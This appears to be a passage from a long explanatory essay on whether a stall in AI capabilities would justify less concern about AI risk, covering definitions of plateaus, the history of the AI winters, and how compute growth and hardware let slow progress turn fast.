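# Would a Plateau in AI Capabilities Justify Less Concern About AI Risk?

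## What would count as a plateau, and why might one make AI safer?

A plateau in artificial intelligence (AI) is a lasting period in which the most capable AI systems improve little. Many people expect one, often because AI research has stalled before, and some conclude that we can worry less about AI's dangers. Both the prediction and the conclusion are open to doubt. The word "plateau" is also ambiguous, because people use it both when models score too high on a single test for it to measure further progress and when everything AI can do stops improving.

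A plateau that began now would begin at a high level of capability. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Developers' methods for controlling and monitoring these models remain imperfect. Expert summaries go out of date within months. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on evidence from before December 2025, listed mathematics that requires novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do.

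### How developers build and test a model

Most current AI systems are built on a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights or parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts text from an enormous collection, piece by piece, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language, code and the world but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

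Post-training turns the base model into one that reasons and carries out tasks. Developers do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a reward makes successful behavior more likely next time. Rewards are easy to give in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer or run the code. For tone or helpfulness, the reward has to come from people's preferences. Models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which made them much better at mathematics and programming. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) regards most such techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that prediction has already produced.

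Developers put ordinary software, known as scaffolding, around the finished model to let it search the web, run programs and keep notes. A model that pursues a goal through such tools is an agent. Scaffolding can improve while the model stays the same, so what people can do with models could still grow somewhat after the models themselves stopped improving. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot call it back.

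Researchers measure the base model and the finished model differently. For the base model they use pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to whatever came next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. Two products built on the same base model can therefore have the same loss but differ greatly in ability.

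Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, measure the capabilities of finished models. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) scores about 158.6. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, tracks another measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. Bengio and colleagues put the time horizon of the best 2025 models at about two and a half hours for 50% reliability, but only 20 to 30 minutes for 80%.

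Good results on all these tests often overstate how useful a system is in real work, a weakness that Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Scores are therefore imperfect evidence of whether AI is progressing or has stalled.

### Four things that people call a plateau

No model can score above 100%, so a benchmark's curve must eventually flatten even if models keep improving, which is known as benchmark saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the test allows in practice. The paper measures how close together the top scores are by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. If the result is *R*, the index is exp(−*R*²), which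 approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. On a test of 400 questions, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 93% give an index of about 0.93, while a fifth-best score of 80% would give about 0.11.

By this index, nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks were saturated. That count should be treated with some caution because the index deliberately discounts test size, treating 400 questions as if they were 20. If all 400 are counted, the index for the 95% and 93% pair drops from 0.93 to 0.24. When Akhtar and colleagues removed the discount, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models' scores bunch together well below the ceiling. Scores on a stagnant test can still rise, and a new kind of model may start them moving again.

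An input to AI can level off too. The main inputs are computing power, data and better algorithms, and people most often expect text data to run short. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate of about ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of high-quality text on the public internet, and models already train on collections approaching that size. Developers can turn to images, video or AI-generated text, though the results are less certain. People also treat pretraining as a whole as an input to the finished product. The dispute that Raschka (2026) took up in November, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, was about that one stage of training.

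AI can progress quickly even when one of the inputs to that progress improves slowly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell slowly from 2022 through 2025, and about seven times faster after that. Finished models still became much more capable during the slow years, and by 2025 more and more of those gains came from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and did better on a range of tests.

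A whole method might also have a limit. Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, used "plateau" for the view that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will never become "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world. In June 2026 he added a note regretting the word. He had meant that language models might keep improving at some things but never acquire certain other abilities, and that the missing abilities are important. He compared them to chess engines, which show no sign of a plateau but are not going to take over the world. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, from 2024, which easily beats the version before it. Yet on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, an engine would level off at 50%, however strong its chess became.

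The example is a good one, but it is persuasive partly because nobody expects a chess engine to learn sports trivia. With language models, people disagree about which gaps are permanent. Novel mathematical insight was on the experts' list of gaps at the end of 2025 but was off it less than a year later.

Only a halt in general ability counts as a plateau under the definition at the start of this section. The OECD describes such a halt in a set of scenarios for 2030 that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. In the scenario where progress stalls, AI quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but it remains unreliable, loses track of what it is doing in longer work, and needs a person to supply context and check the results. The OECD compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. In software, at least, frontier models have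 already passed the level at which progress stops in that scenario. Inferring such a halt from a saturated test or a scarce input requires a further argument that nothing else will compensate.

An AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest in AI research, differs from a plateau because technical progress can continue during a winter. In the OECD's scenario, a large drop in investment could cause a stall, as could diminishing returns from larger training runs or a lack of new algorithms. The computing power used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which takes a great deal of capital, so a collapse in funding would quickly slow that growth. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year, and developing them depends less on large budgets. Investors can also keep paying for a while after capabilities stop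 rising.

### From a stall to less concern

The dangers that people have in mind are of several kinds, and a stall would not affect them all equally.

- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance to commit fraud, break into computer networks or develop biological weapons.
- Accidents by autonomous systems: an agent makes a damaging mistake while acting with little supervision, before anyone can step in.
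- Loss of human control: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.
- Social disruption: widespread, ordinary use does harm, for example by costing people their jobs or weakening their judgment.

A plateau could plausibly make AI safer. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so governments can either act early on poor information or wait and leave people exposed. If capabilities stopped improving, the evidence could catch up. Researchers could study one generation of models long enough to understand it, and companies could fix weaknesses without attackers getting a stronger tool a few months later. Harms that only a much more capable AI could cause would not occur while the plateau lasted.

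But to get from there to the conclusion that people can relax, one has to accept four premises:

1. Progress in AI has stalled or soon will.
2. The stall will last.
3. AI at the present level is not very dangerous.
4. Precautions can wait until progress resumes.

People usually defend the claim about a stall with history. Some point to AI's own slow periods, and others to technologies whose growth followed an S-curve, nearly exponential at first and then flattening towards a ceiling. Both groups estimate a probability by comparing the new case with a set of past cases, called a reference class, and choosing a different class can give a very different estimate.

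The other premises get less attention and often go unstated. An analysis from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, comes fairly close to the whole argument. Its author holds that AI firms are not very close to building a system that could threaten humanity, so policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, but grants that developers must eventually face the larger danger if they want to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. This position is milder than the four premises together, because it shifts effort from one set of risks to another without changing the total. It also depends on how far away dangerous AI is, rather than on a halt in progress.

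The conclusion fails if any of the four premises is false. If AI progress has not stalled and is not going to, the argument has no basis. If the stall lasts only a year or two, people who abandoned their precautions will have little time to rebuild them. They may also face an overhang, a stock of unused resources such as chips or untested ideas that allows a sudden gain in capabilities once somebody removes the obstacle to progress.

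If instead the stall is long but present AI is already dangerous, the danger remains and more people gain access to the technology. Whether present AI is already dangerous depends on the risk. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, while criminals and state-backed attackers were already using AI in their operations.

Even a long plateau would not be a good reason to delay precautions. Some take years to develop, and a quiet period would be the time to develop them. An article in Tech Policy Press adds another reason. Early faults in language models did little damage because hardly anyone relied on them yet. If a new kind of AI arrived after a plateau, businesses and the public would already be used to the technology. They could adopt it much faster, leaving far less time to discover faults before they did much damage.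 Only a permanent plateau would remove this difficulty, and it is much harder to show that progress has stopped permanently than that it has stopped for a long time.

An argument with four plausible premises can still have a doubtful conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each premise a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. But concern is a matter of degree, so someone who comes to think a long stall is more likely should also think that much more capable AI is further off, and should lower their estimate of near-term harm from it. That lower estimate is a reason to drop precautions only if the other premises also hold.

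People can also reject the argument without believing in fast progress. Someone who expects decades of stagnation can still think that today's systems do enough harm to justify strict rules. Byrnes doubts that language models will ever become transformative, but he is still worried because he expects that other methods eventually will. He complains that people often treat doubts about language models as an answer to the whole problem. One of his examples is the writer Venkatesh Rao, who argued that a powerful agent would need a robot body and treated this as close to a refutation, although people could build AI with robot bodies. Another is Sarah Constantin's essay "Why I am not an AI doomer", which Byrnes thought needed a different title. Constantin accepts that artificial general intelligence is possible, that it would by default kill everyone, and that making it value human life is very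 hard and perhaps impossible. She disputes only that it will come soon and through larger language models.

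## What slowed during the AI winters, and what kept improving?

People who expect AI progress to stall often point to two AI winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Funding fell in both, though in the first it fell mainly for particular projects and laboratories. Public interest collapsed only in the second. In each winter, the method that most of the field was counting on stalled. Computers became faster throughout, and researchers kept getting results, some of which today's AI depends on.

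### What people had expected

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He also expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, with a range of 13 to 30. In 1962 he put the date at 1978, and by 1970 he had moved it to 1994, give or take ten years. He thought that such a machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" after which machines would do all the scientific work. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

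These forecasts were much too optimistic, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many of the original texts for the funder Open Philanthropy, concluded that later writers commonly exaggerate the period's hype about human-level AI, which he found peaked between 1956 and 1973. His clearest example is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The journalist also wrote that a robot, Shakey, could explore the moon for months by itself, when it could barely get down a straight corridor, and gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

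Muehlhauser is less convincing about Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage people keep the jobs in which they have a comparative advantage. But comparative advantage determines who does a job when both people and machines could do it, so Simon may have meant his prediction literally. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column for Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh quotes another of Simon's predictions from 1960, that machines would match the brain's problem-solving abilities within ten years.

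The earliest known survey of expert opinion, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of these, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. So about three quarters thought it was more than two decades away, even before the funding cuts that supposedly curbed the field's optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had suggested in 1961 that tasks like recognizing patterns might need a new type of computer. Muehlhauser thinks that someone who had spent more than 40 hours studying the field's prospects at the time would probably have sided with sceptics like Shannon, though he admits it is hard to be sure in hindsight.

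### The first winter

Machine translation lost its funding first. The US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had paid for the research for about a decade, and in 1964 their joint working group set up a committee under John Pierce of Bell Labs to assess it. *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) recounts that the committee considered only the translation of Russian documents for American scientists and officials. It asked early on whether there was a shortage of translators and found none. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

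The committee also found that readers took about twice as long over raw machine output as over a good human translation, so a human translator was cheaper for a document with more than 20 readers. When people corrected the output first, an Air Force unit needed 109 days per document, compared with at least 65 for outside contractors. In 1966 the committee concluded that there was no prospect of useful machine translation. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that enthusiasm for it had faded.

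Hutchins thinks some of this was unfair. The committee compared general-purpose systems, two of them still experimental, with a 1954 demonstration that its builders had designed around a small set of sentences. It also put government spending on the field at $20 million, when $12–13 million was probably closer. But he agrees that the translations were bad. The US government largely stopped paying for machine translation research for some twenty years, though funding had begun to decline earlier, and the project at Georgetown University had received none after 1963. Lack of demand was also a large part of the case against machine translation. The committee members allowed that they might have taken a different attitude if there had been a pressing need.

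Neural networks came next. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, a machine that learned to classify images from a 400-pixel camera by adjusting 512 weights. In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with only one layer of adjustable weights cannot learn certain simple patterns. The standard example is "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. A single unit multiplies the inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and gives 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. It must give 1 when only one input is 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *t*, and their sum must exceed 2*t*. It must give 0 when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative. It must also give 0 when both inputs are 1, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ cannot exceed *t*. No weights can meet all of these conditions, because 2*t* is at least *t* when *t* is not negative.

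An extra layer between input and output removes this limit, but researchers at the time had no established way to train such a network. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing. The proof was correct but covered only one simple design, and funders treated it as a reason to give up on neural networks in general.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which provided most of the American funding for AI, faced pressure that was partly political. During the Vietnam War, Congress worried about military influence over universities, and in 1969 it passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research with direct military use. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2009), the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson describes how this pushed the field towards applications.

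Accounts differ on how much money the agency withdrew. In an essay for Technology Stories, a historian dates the first cuts to around 1970 and blames broken promises. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, although officials wanted more reports and more tangible results. Both accounts could be right, because the agency did cut elsewhere. It moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute.

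It also ended a speech recognition program that it had funded at $3 million a year for five years, even though the technology was improving. A Carnegie Mellon system had come close to the program's targets and may have exceeded them, but nobody had settled the details of the test in advance, and some of the agency's managers judged the program a failure.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI in 1972. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) included comments from other scientists, among them Donald Michie, who ran the country's most important AI laboratory. According to the Royal Society (2025), Lighthill approved of factory automation and of computers as tools for psychology and neurology, but was far more dismissive of AI as a science in its own right. The government then ended its support for AI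 research at all but two universities.

The Lighthill report was not an independent assessment of how AI was doing. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) showed that the council had steered Lighthill beforehand, and that he had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Haigh goes further, arguing that the council commissioned the report to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory.

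Interest in AI grew during these years. Haigh found that membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, growing far faster than its parent society. Printed mentions of artificial intelligence also became steadily more common through the decade. Haigh concludes that the first winter never happened, and that the story of one comes from a few elite laboratories whose members later wrote the memoirs. His figures are good evidence of the community's size, but its members could still have been getting disappointing results.

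Other historians date the first winter from 1973 or 1974, or trace the disillusionment back to the translation report of 1966. Nilsson counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years. But the histories Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had realized how hard human-level AI would be. Daniel Crevier, who wrote one of them, says an intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than at the end of the 1960s. Yet during the 1970s researchers built MYCIN, a program that helped doctors diagnose blood infections, and first used statistical models to recognize continuous speech.

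### The second winter

MYCIN was an early expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. To build such a system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialists, wrote their judgments as rules and ran the rules on test cases. The engineer then traced each mistake to the rule that caused it and asked the specialists what should change. The best-known commercial system, XCON, determined which parts to include in each order for the computer maker DEC. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

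Governments also increased their spending on AI. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, 2024) describes how the Stanford professor Edward Feigenbaum persuaded Americans that the project threatened their lead in computing. In 1983 DARPA began its Strategic Computing program, which it planned to fund with $1 billion over ten years. Total federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. In Britain, a new program restored the funding lost after Lighthill's report.

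Muehlhauser describes this boom as mainly about narrow commercial products. The forecasts he worked from include only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power and had little connection to expert systems. Many researchers were uneasy about the hype. At a 1984 conference, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case, the "AI winter", in which military projects would fail, startups would go under and funding would dry up for anything connected with AI.

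Much of that happened. Expert systems, which were meant to replace scarce experts, gave unreliable answers when a case fell outside their rules. They also could not learn, so people had to update them by hand whenever the business changed. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its rules and the software around them. Few companies could afford that, particularly when a shortage of specialists had pushed up wages.

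The market for specialized computers collapsed for a different reason. Several firms sold machines with processors designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun, which had many more customers, soon overtook these machines at far lower cost. Advances in computing therefore helped destroy part of the AI industry. DARPA gave up its plan for a self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted its attention from AI to high-performance computing. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without the commercial success that Japan's competitors had feared.

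This time public interest fell too. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (2024) that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. By 2010, artificial intelligence was mentioned in print less than a third as often as at its peak. Grants became harder to get, although universities seem to have kept their AI courses and most of their established staff. In South Korea, however, funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

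Counts of this kind miss a lot of work that people had stopped calling AI. Companies kept using rule-based programs under names such as "business logic". The National Research Council counted about 100 AI-related patents issued in the United States in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996. Changes in the rules on patenting algorithms explain some of that rise, but probably not all of it.

### Results from the winter years

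In 1986, at the height of the expert-systems boom, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper that popularized backpropagation, the missing method for training networks with several layers. The algorithm starts from the error in the network's output and works backward through the layers, using calculus to find how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers still train models this way.

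For a long time the method had few uses, because it needed more data and computing power than most people had. Bell Labs applied it to handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial machines were using the resulting system to read bank checks. Neural networks still remained marginal until the 2010s. Most of the field's leading laboratories had dismissed them, so the work continued in psychology and engineering departments, and in Canada. In 2012 a network that Hinton built with two students easily won a major image-recognition contest.

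Speech recognition improved through both winters. In the late 1970s an IBM program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words took roughly an hour to decode one sentence. Its creators, James and Janet Baker, later founded a company that in 1997 sold a program with a 23,000-word vocabulary that took dictation on an ordinary personal computer. Pierce, who had been right about machine translation in 1966, had scorned people in 1969 for thinking that flexible recognition of continuous speech was possible. His scepticism held up for about ten years, but within thirty it had proved wrong.

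The best chess programs also kept getting stronger, and neither winter is easy to see in a graph of their playing strength. In 1997, in the middle of the second winter, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years later than Simon had predicted. But chess is weak evidence about AI in general because, as Haigh points out in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), the techniques that succeeded at it had little relevance to other tasks.

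Computers kept getting faster throughout the AI winters. In 1961, Minsky thought the IBM 704, a computer from 1954, might conceivably match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A Samsung phone from 2015 does about 2.9 million times as many calculations per second as the 704. Faster machines were a large part of what made neural networks and statistical speech recognition practical.

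So the winters show that the dominant method can stop producing progress, not that AI as a whole stopped improving. Researchers put their hopes first in general reasoning programs and then in expert systems, but neither led to general intelligence. Neural networks, which eventually succeeded them, already existed but needed decades of further work. Anyone who thinks large language models are a dead end can fairly cite this history.

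### The 1980s boom and the present one

In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) compares language models with expert systems. He leaves aside the technical arguments about language models and asks what usually happens to an AI technique once people understand its limits. He sees clear similarities. In both cases, excitement about one technique dominates research, and the technique needs specialized hardware. Both are also ways of capturing human knowledge, although developers of language models extract it automatically from text. This avoids the slow and expensive interviews that expert systems depended on, but the knowledge may be inaccurate and is hard for people to inspect.

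The AI industry is much larger now than it was in the 1980s. Senator puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024, which is about 85 times as much after inflation. At the main American AI conference, eight papers had "expert" in their titles in 1980, while the number with language models in their titles rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025. Some of the richest companies in the world now supply the hardware, whereas manufacturers built Lisp machines in small numbers and sold them mainly to research laboratories.

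Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology falls short of inflated expectations and funding dries up, as happened with expert systems. In realism, the boom deflates slowly and the technique becomes one tool among many. In what he calls explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. He hopes for a slow deflation and considers it far more likely than either superhuman AI or a disaster.

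That forecast quickly became outdated. Senator wrote in 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-5, and cited a finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Since then, models have begun to finish day-long software tasks and settle famous mathematical problems, and expert systems never did anything comparable. His comparison is more useful as a guide to how investors and managers behave when a product disappoints them.

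### How much can two winters tell us?

Two cases give a very uncertain base rate. If two winters began in the 70 years since 1956, and winters begin at random at a constant rate, the chance that another begins in the next ten years is 1 − exp(−10 × 2/70), or about 25%. If Haigh is right that there was only one, the chance is about 13%. Even if two is correct, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-year chance runs from about 3% to 64%.

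Counting booms gives a different answer. Both earlier booms ended in busts, so Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from very few cases, gives the present one a (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%, chance of ending the same way, with no indication of when. But historians identify past booms by the busts that ended them, so busts are bound to look common. The present boom, which followed the image-recognition contest of 2012, has already lasted 14 years.

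These figures all concern winters. The record contains no clear case of a plateau in general ability, because no system of the 1970s or 1980s had much of it. Anyone who expects a winter to cause a plateau must also assume that progress now depends on large budgets in a way that the invention of backpropagation did not. That assumption is plausible for the largest training runs but less so for better algorithms.

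The conditions that made AI vulnerable to funding cuts have also changed. Early AI depended on a few government offices because it had almost nothing to sell, and a decision in one of them could end a line of research. Today people and companies pay for models directly, and investment comes mostly from many private investors and some very large firms. According to figures Senator cites, 78% of organizations were already using AI for at least one function. In the late 1990s, after two decades of commercial effort, perhaps 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use.

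Large revenues and a wide user base make it unlikely that AI will be abandoned as expert systems were. They are less likely to sustain the rapid growth in spending on research and training, which depends on what investors expect to earn later. Investors can be disappointed even when a technology works, and Haigh gives the example of Cisco, a networking equipment maker that was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its investors were right that the internet would be important, but a quarter of a century later Cisco was no longer among the 50 most valuable companies, despite higher sales and profits.

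## How can decades of slow gains be followed by fast ones?

Someone looking back in 2010 on fifty years of AI research had good reason to expect more slow decades. Few programs could do anything beyond the task they were built for. Progress then became much faster. This can happen when steady growth reaches a level that people notice, when an input such as computing power starts growing faster, or when an existing method gets the hardware and data it needs.

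### Steady growth can look flat

Suppose that the computing power available to AI starts at a millionth of what it would take to match a person, and doubles every year. It reaches a thousandth of the human level after ten years and is still below 1% after 13. It then passes 13% in year 17 and 52% in year 19, and reaches the human level in year 20, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The last year adds as much as all the earlier years together. Someone who extended a straight line from the first 13 years would predict a further wait of nearly 1,600 years instead of seven.

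The roboticist Hans Moravec used these assumptions when debating the economist Robin Hanson in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998). Another participant, Anders Sandberg, thought Moravec's estimate of the human level might be ten or a hundred times too low. With yearly doubling, even a hundredfold error delays the result by less than seven years. The model is much more sensitive to the assumption that doubling continues. If growth stopped in year 13, the record up to then would be the same, so a flat start is compatible with success in seven years but isn't evidence for it.

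An ability that improves at a steady rate can also take people by surprise. In chess, a player whose Elo rating is *d* points below an opponent's can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the available points. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) charts the best programs' rise from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to more than 2,700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. Against a champion rated 2,800, a program that improved at exactly that rate would have scored less than 4% for the first 31 years, then climbed to 36% over the last ten. A good club player rated 1,800 would have seen the change earlier, going from winning nearly every game in the late 1960s to losing nearly every game twenty years later.

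So the rise looks sudden to any one player, although programs took a long time to pass all of them. The research group AI Impacts estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. AI Impacts (2020) found that Go took more than 30 years, but that image classification took only three to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. The blogger Scott Alexander had once been persuaded that AI would race through the human range, but in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* he found the chess evidence against this very convincing. He also noted that Go programs had improved gradually until AlphaGo made a big leap. AlphaGo's developers had used far more computing power than was usual at the time.

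### The inputs can change pace

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec blamed AI's slow decades on its computers. He wrote that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to AI programs barely moved from 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) because researchers switched to cheaper machines. They had used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s but were working on $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, so their spending per machine fell about as fast as machines improved. Around 1990 the cost could hardly fall any further, so researchers began to get the full benefit of faster chips. By 1998 a typical program had 500 MIPS.

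He put the human level at 100 million MIPS and expected cheap computers to reach it in the 2020s. He got this figure by estimating that a vision program needs about 1,000 MIPS to do the work of the retina and multiplying by 100,000, since the brain is about that many times larger. A graphics card that costs around $2,000 now does roughly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, about what he predicted. But training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, so he probably underestimated how much computing power it would take to create such a system.

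Hanson doubted that computing power had been the main obstacle. If progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, he asked, why not dismiss most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest? Moravec conceded that ten people could not do all the necessary trial and error, however good their computers. Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples, such as chess, vision and speech, were problems that many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Those researchers worked on problems where they thought progress was limited by how much knowledge a program contained, and a faster machine might not help with that. The objection was fair in 1998, but it is weaker now because language models acquire their knowledge through training, so more computing power also gives them more knowledge.

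Later measurements support only part of Moravec's story. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many arithmetic operations it took to train each of 123 notable systems. Before 2010, the number of operations doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with improvements in chips. At that rate it grows more than 100,000-fold over 30 years, whereas Moravec reported almost no growth.

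Moravec charted the speed of the computers that ordinary AI projects used, whereas the other record tracks the total computation in each training run, which also grows when people let the computer run for longer. Famous systems may have had better machines than most. The trend in training computation before 2010 is based on only 19 systems over 58 years, too few to rule out a pause of a decade or more. Moravec's stall is plausible for the average laboratory, but the evidence that it affected the leading systems is weak.

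The speed-up after 2010 is much clearer. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute, the number of operations used in training, began to double about every six months. The 20 doublings in Moravec's model would take 35 years at the old rate and ten at the new one.

Better chips explain only a small part of the recent fivefold yearly growth. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. Most of the rest comes from spending on training, which has risen 3.5-fold a year. Moravec described the opposite situation, in which falling budgets cancelled out the gains in hardware.

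People can easily see a stall in such data where there is none. In 2021, Lyzhov argued that growth in training compute had stalled, because the largest training run of 2020, for GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues thought Lyzhov found a stall because the analysis included too few systems and treated them all as one trend, when a separate group of exceptionally large projects had appeared in late 2015. The largest training runs have since grown about 10,000-fold.

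### A method can wait for its inputs

Neural networks did not succeed until suitable hardware was available. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation to 1963, more than twenty years before the paper that popularized it. By 1989 researchers had combined it with convolutional networks, a design well suited to images, but most of the field took about two more decades to accept that deep networks were promising.

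Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which takes a huge number of simple operations that can be done at the same time. Ordinary processors were badly suited to this because they do only a few operations at once and can fetch only a little data at a time. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market nobody could afford to keep improving them.

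Hardware made for video games happened to solve the problem. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do many simple operations in parallel, and gamers had created a large market for them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) says that GPUs could speed up training by a factor of 50 or more. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

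AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, needed both the chips and a new collection of data. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that networks of this kind had required too much computation to use on a large scale with detailed images. They trained theirs on about 1.2 million labeled pictures, using two gaming GPUs for five to six days. The network's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The researchers expected that simply waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets would improve their results.

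AlexNet also added some newer techniques to the old idea. One was a simpler rule for each unit's output, which cut the number of training steps sixfold in a test on a smaller network. But these techniques would not have been enough without the new computer.

We can say only in hindsight that neural networks were "waiting" for better hardware. In 1995, their record was also consistent with a method that would never work very well, and Hooker admits that it is hard to tell whether a neglected idea would succeed on different hardware. The hardware that neural networks needed came from demand for video games, which nobody could have predicted by studying AI research.

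### How often does technology jump?

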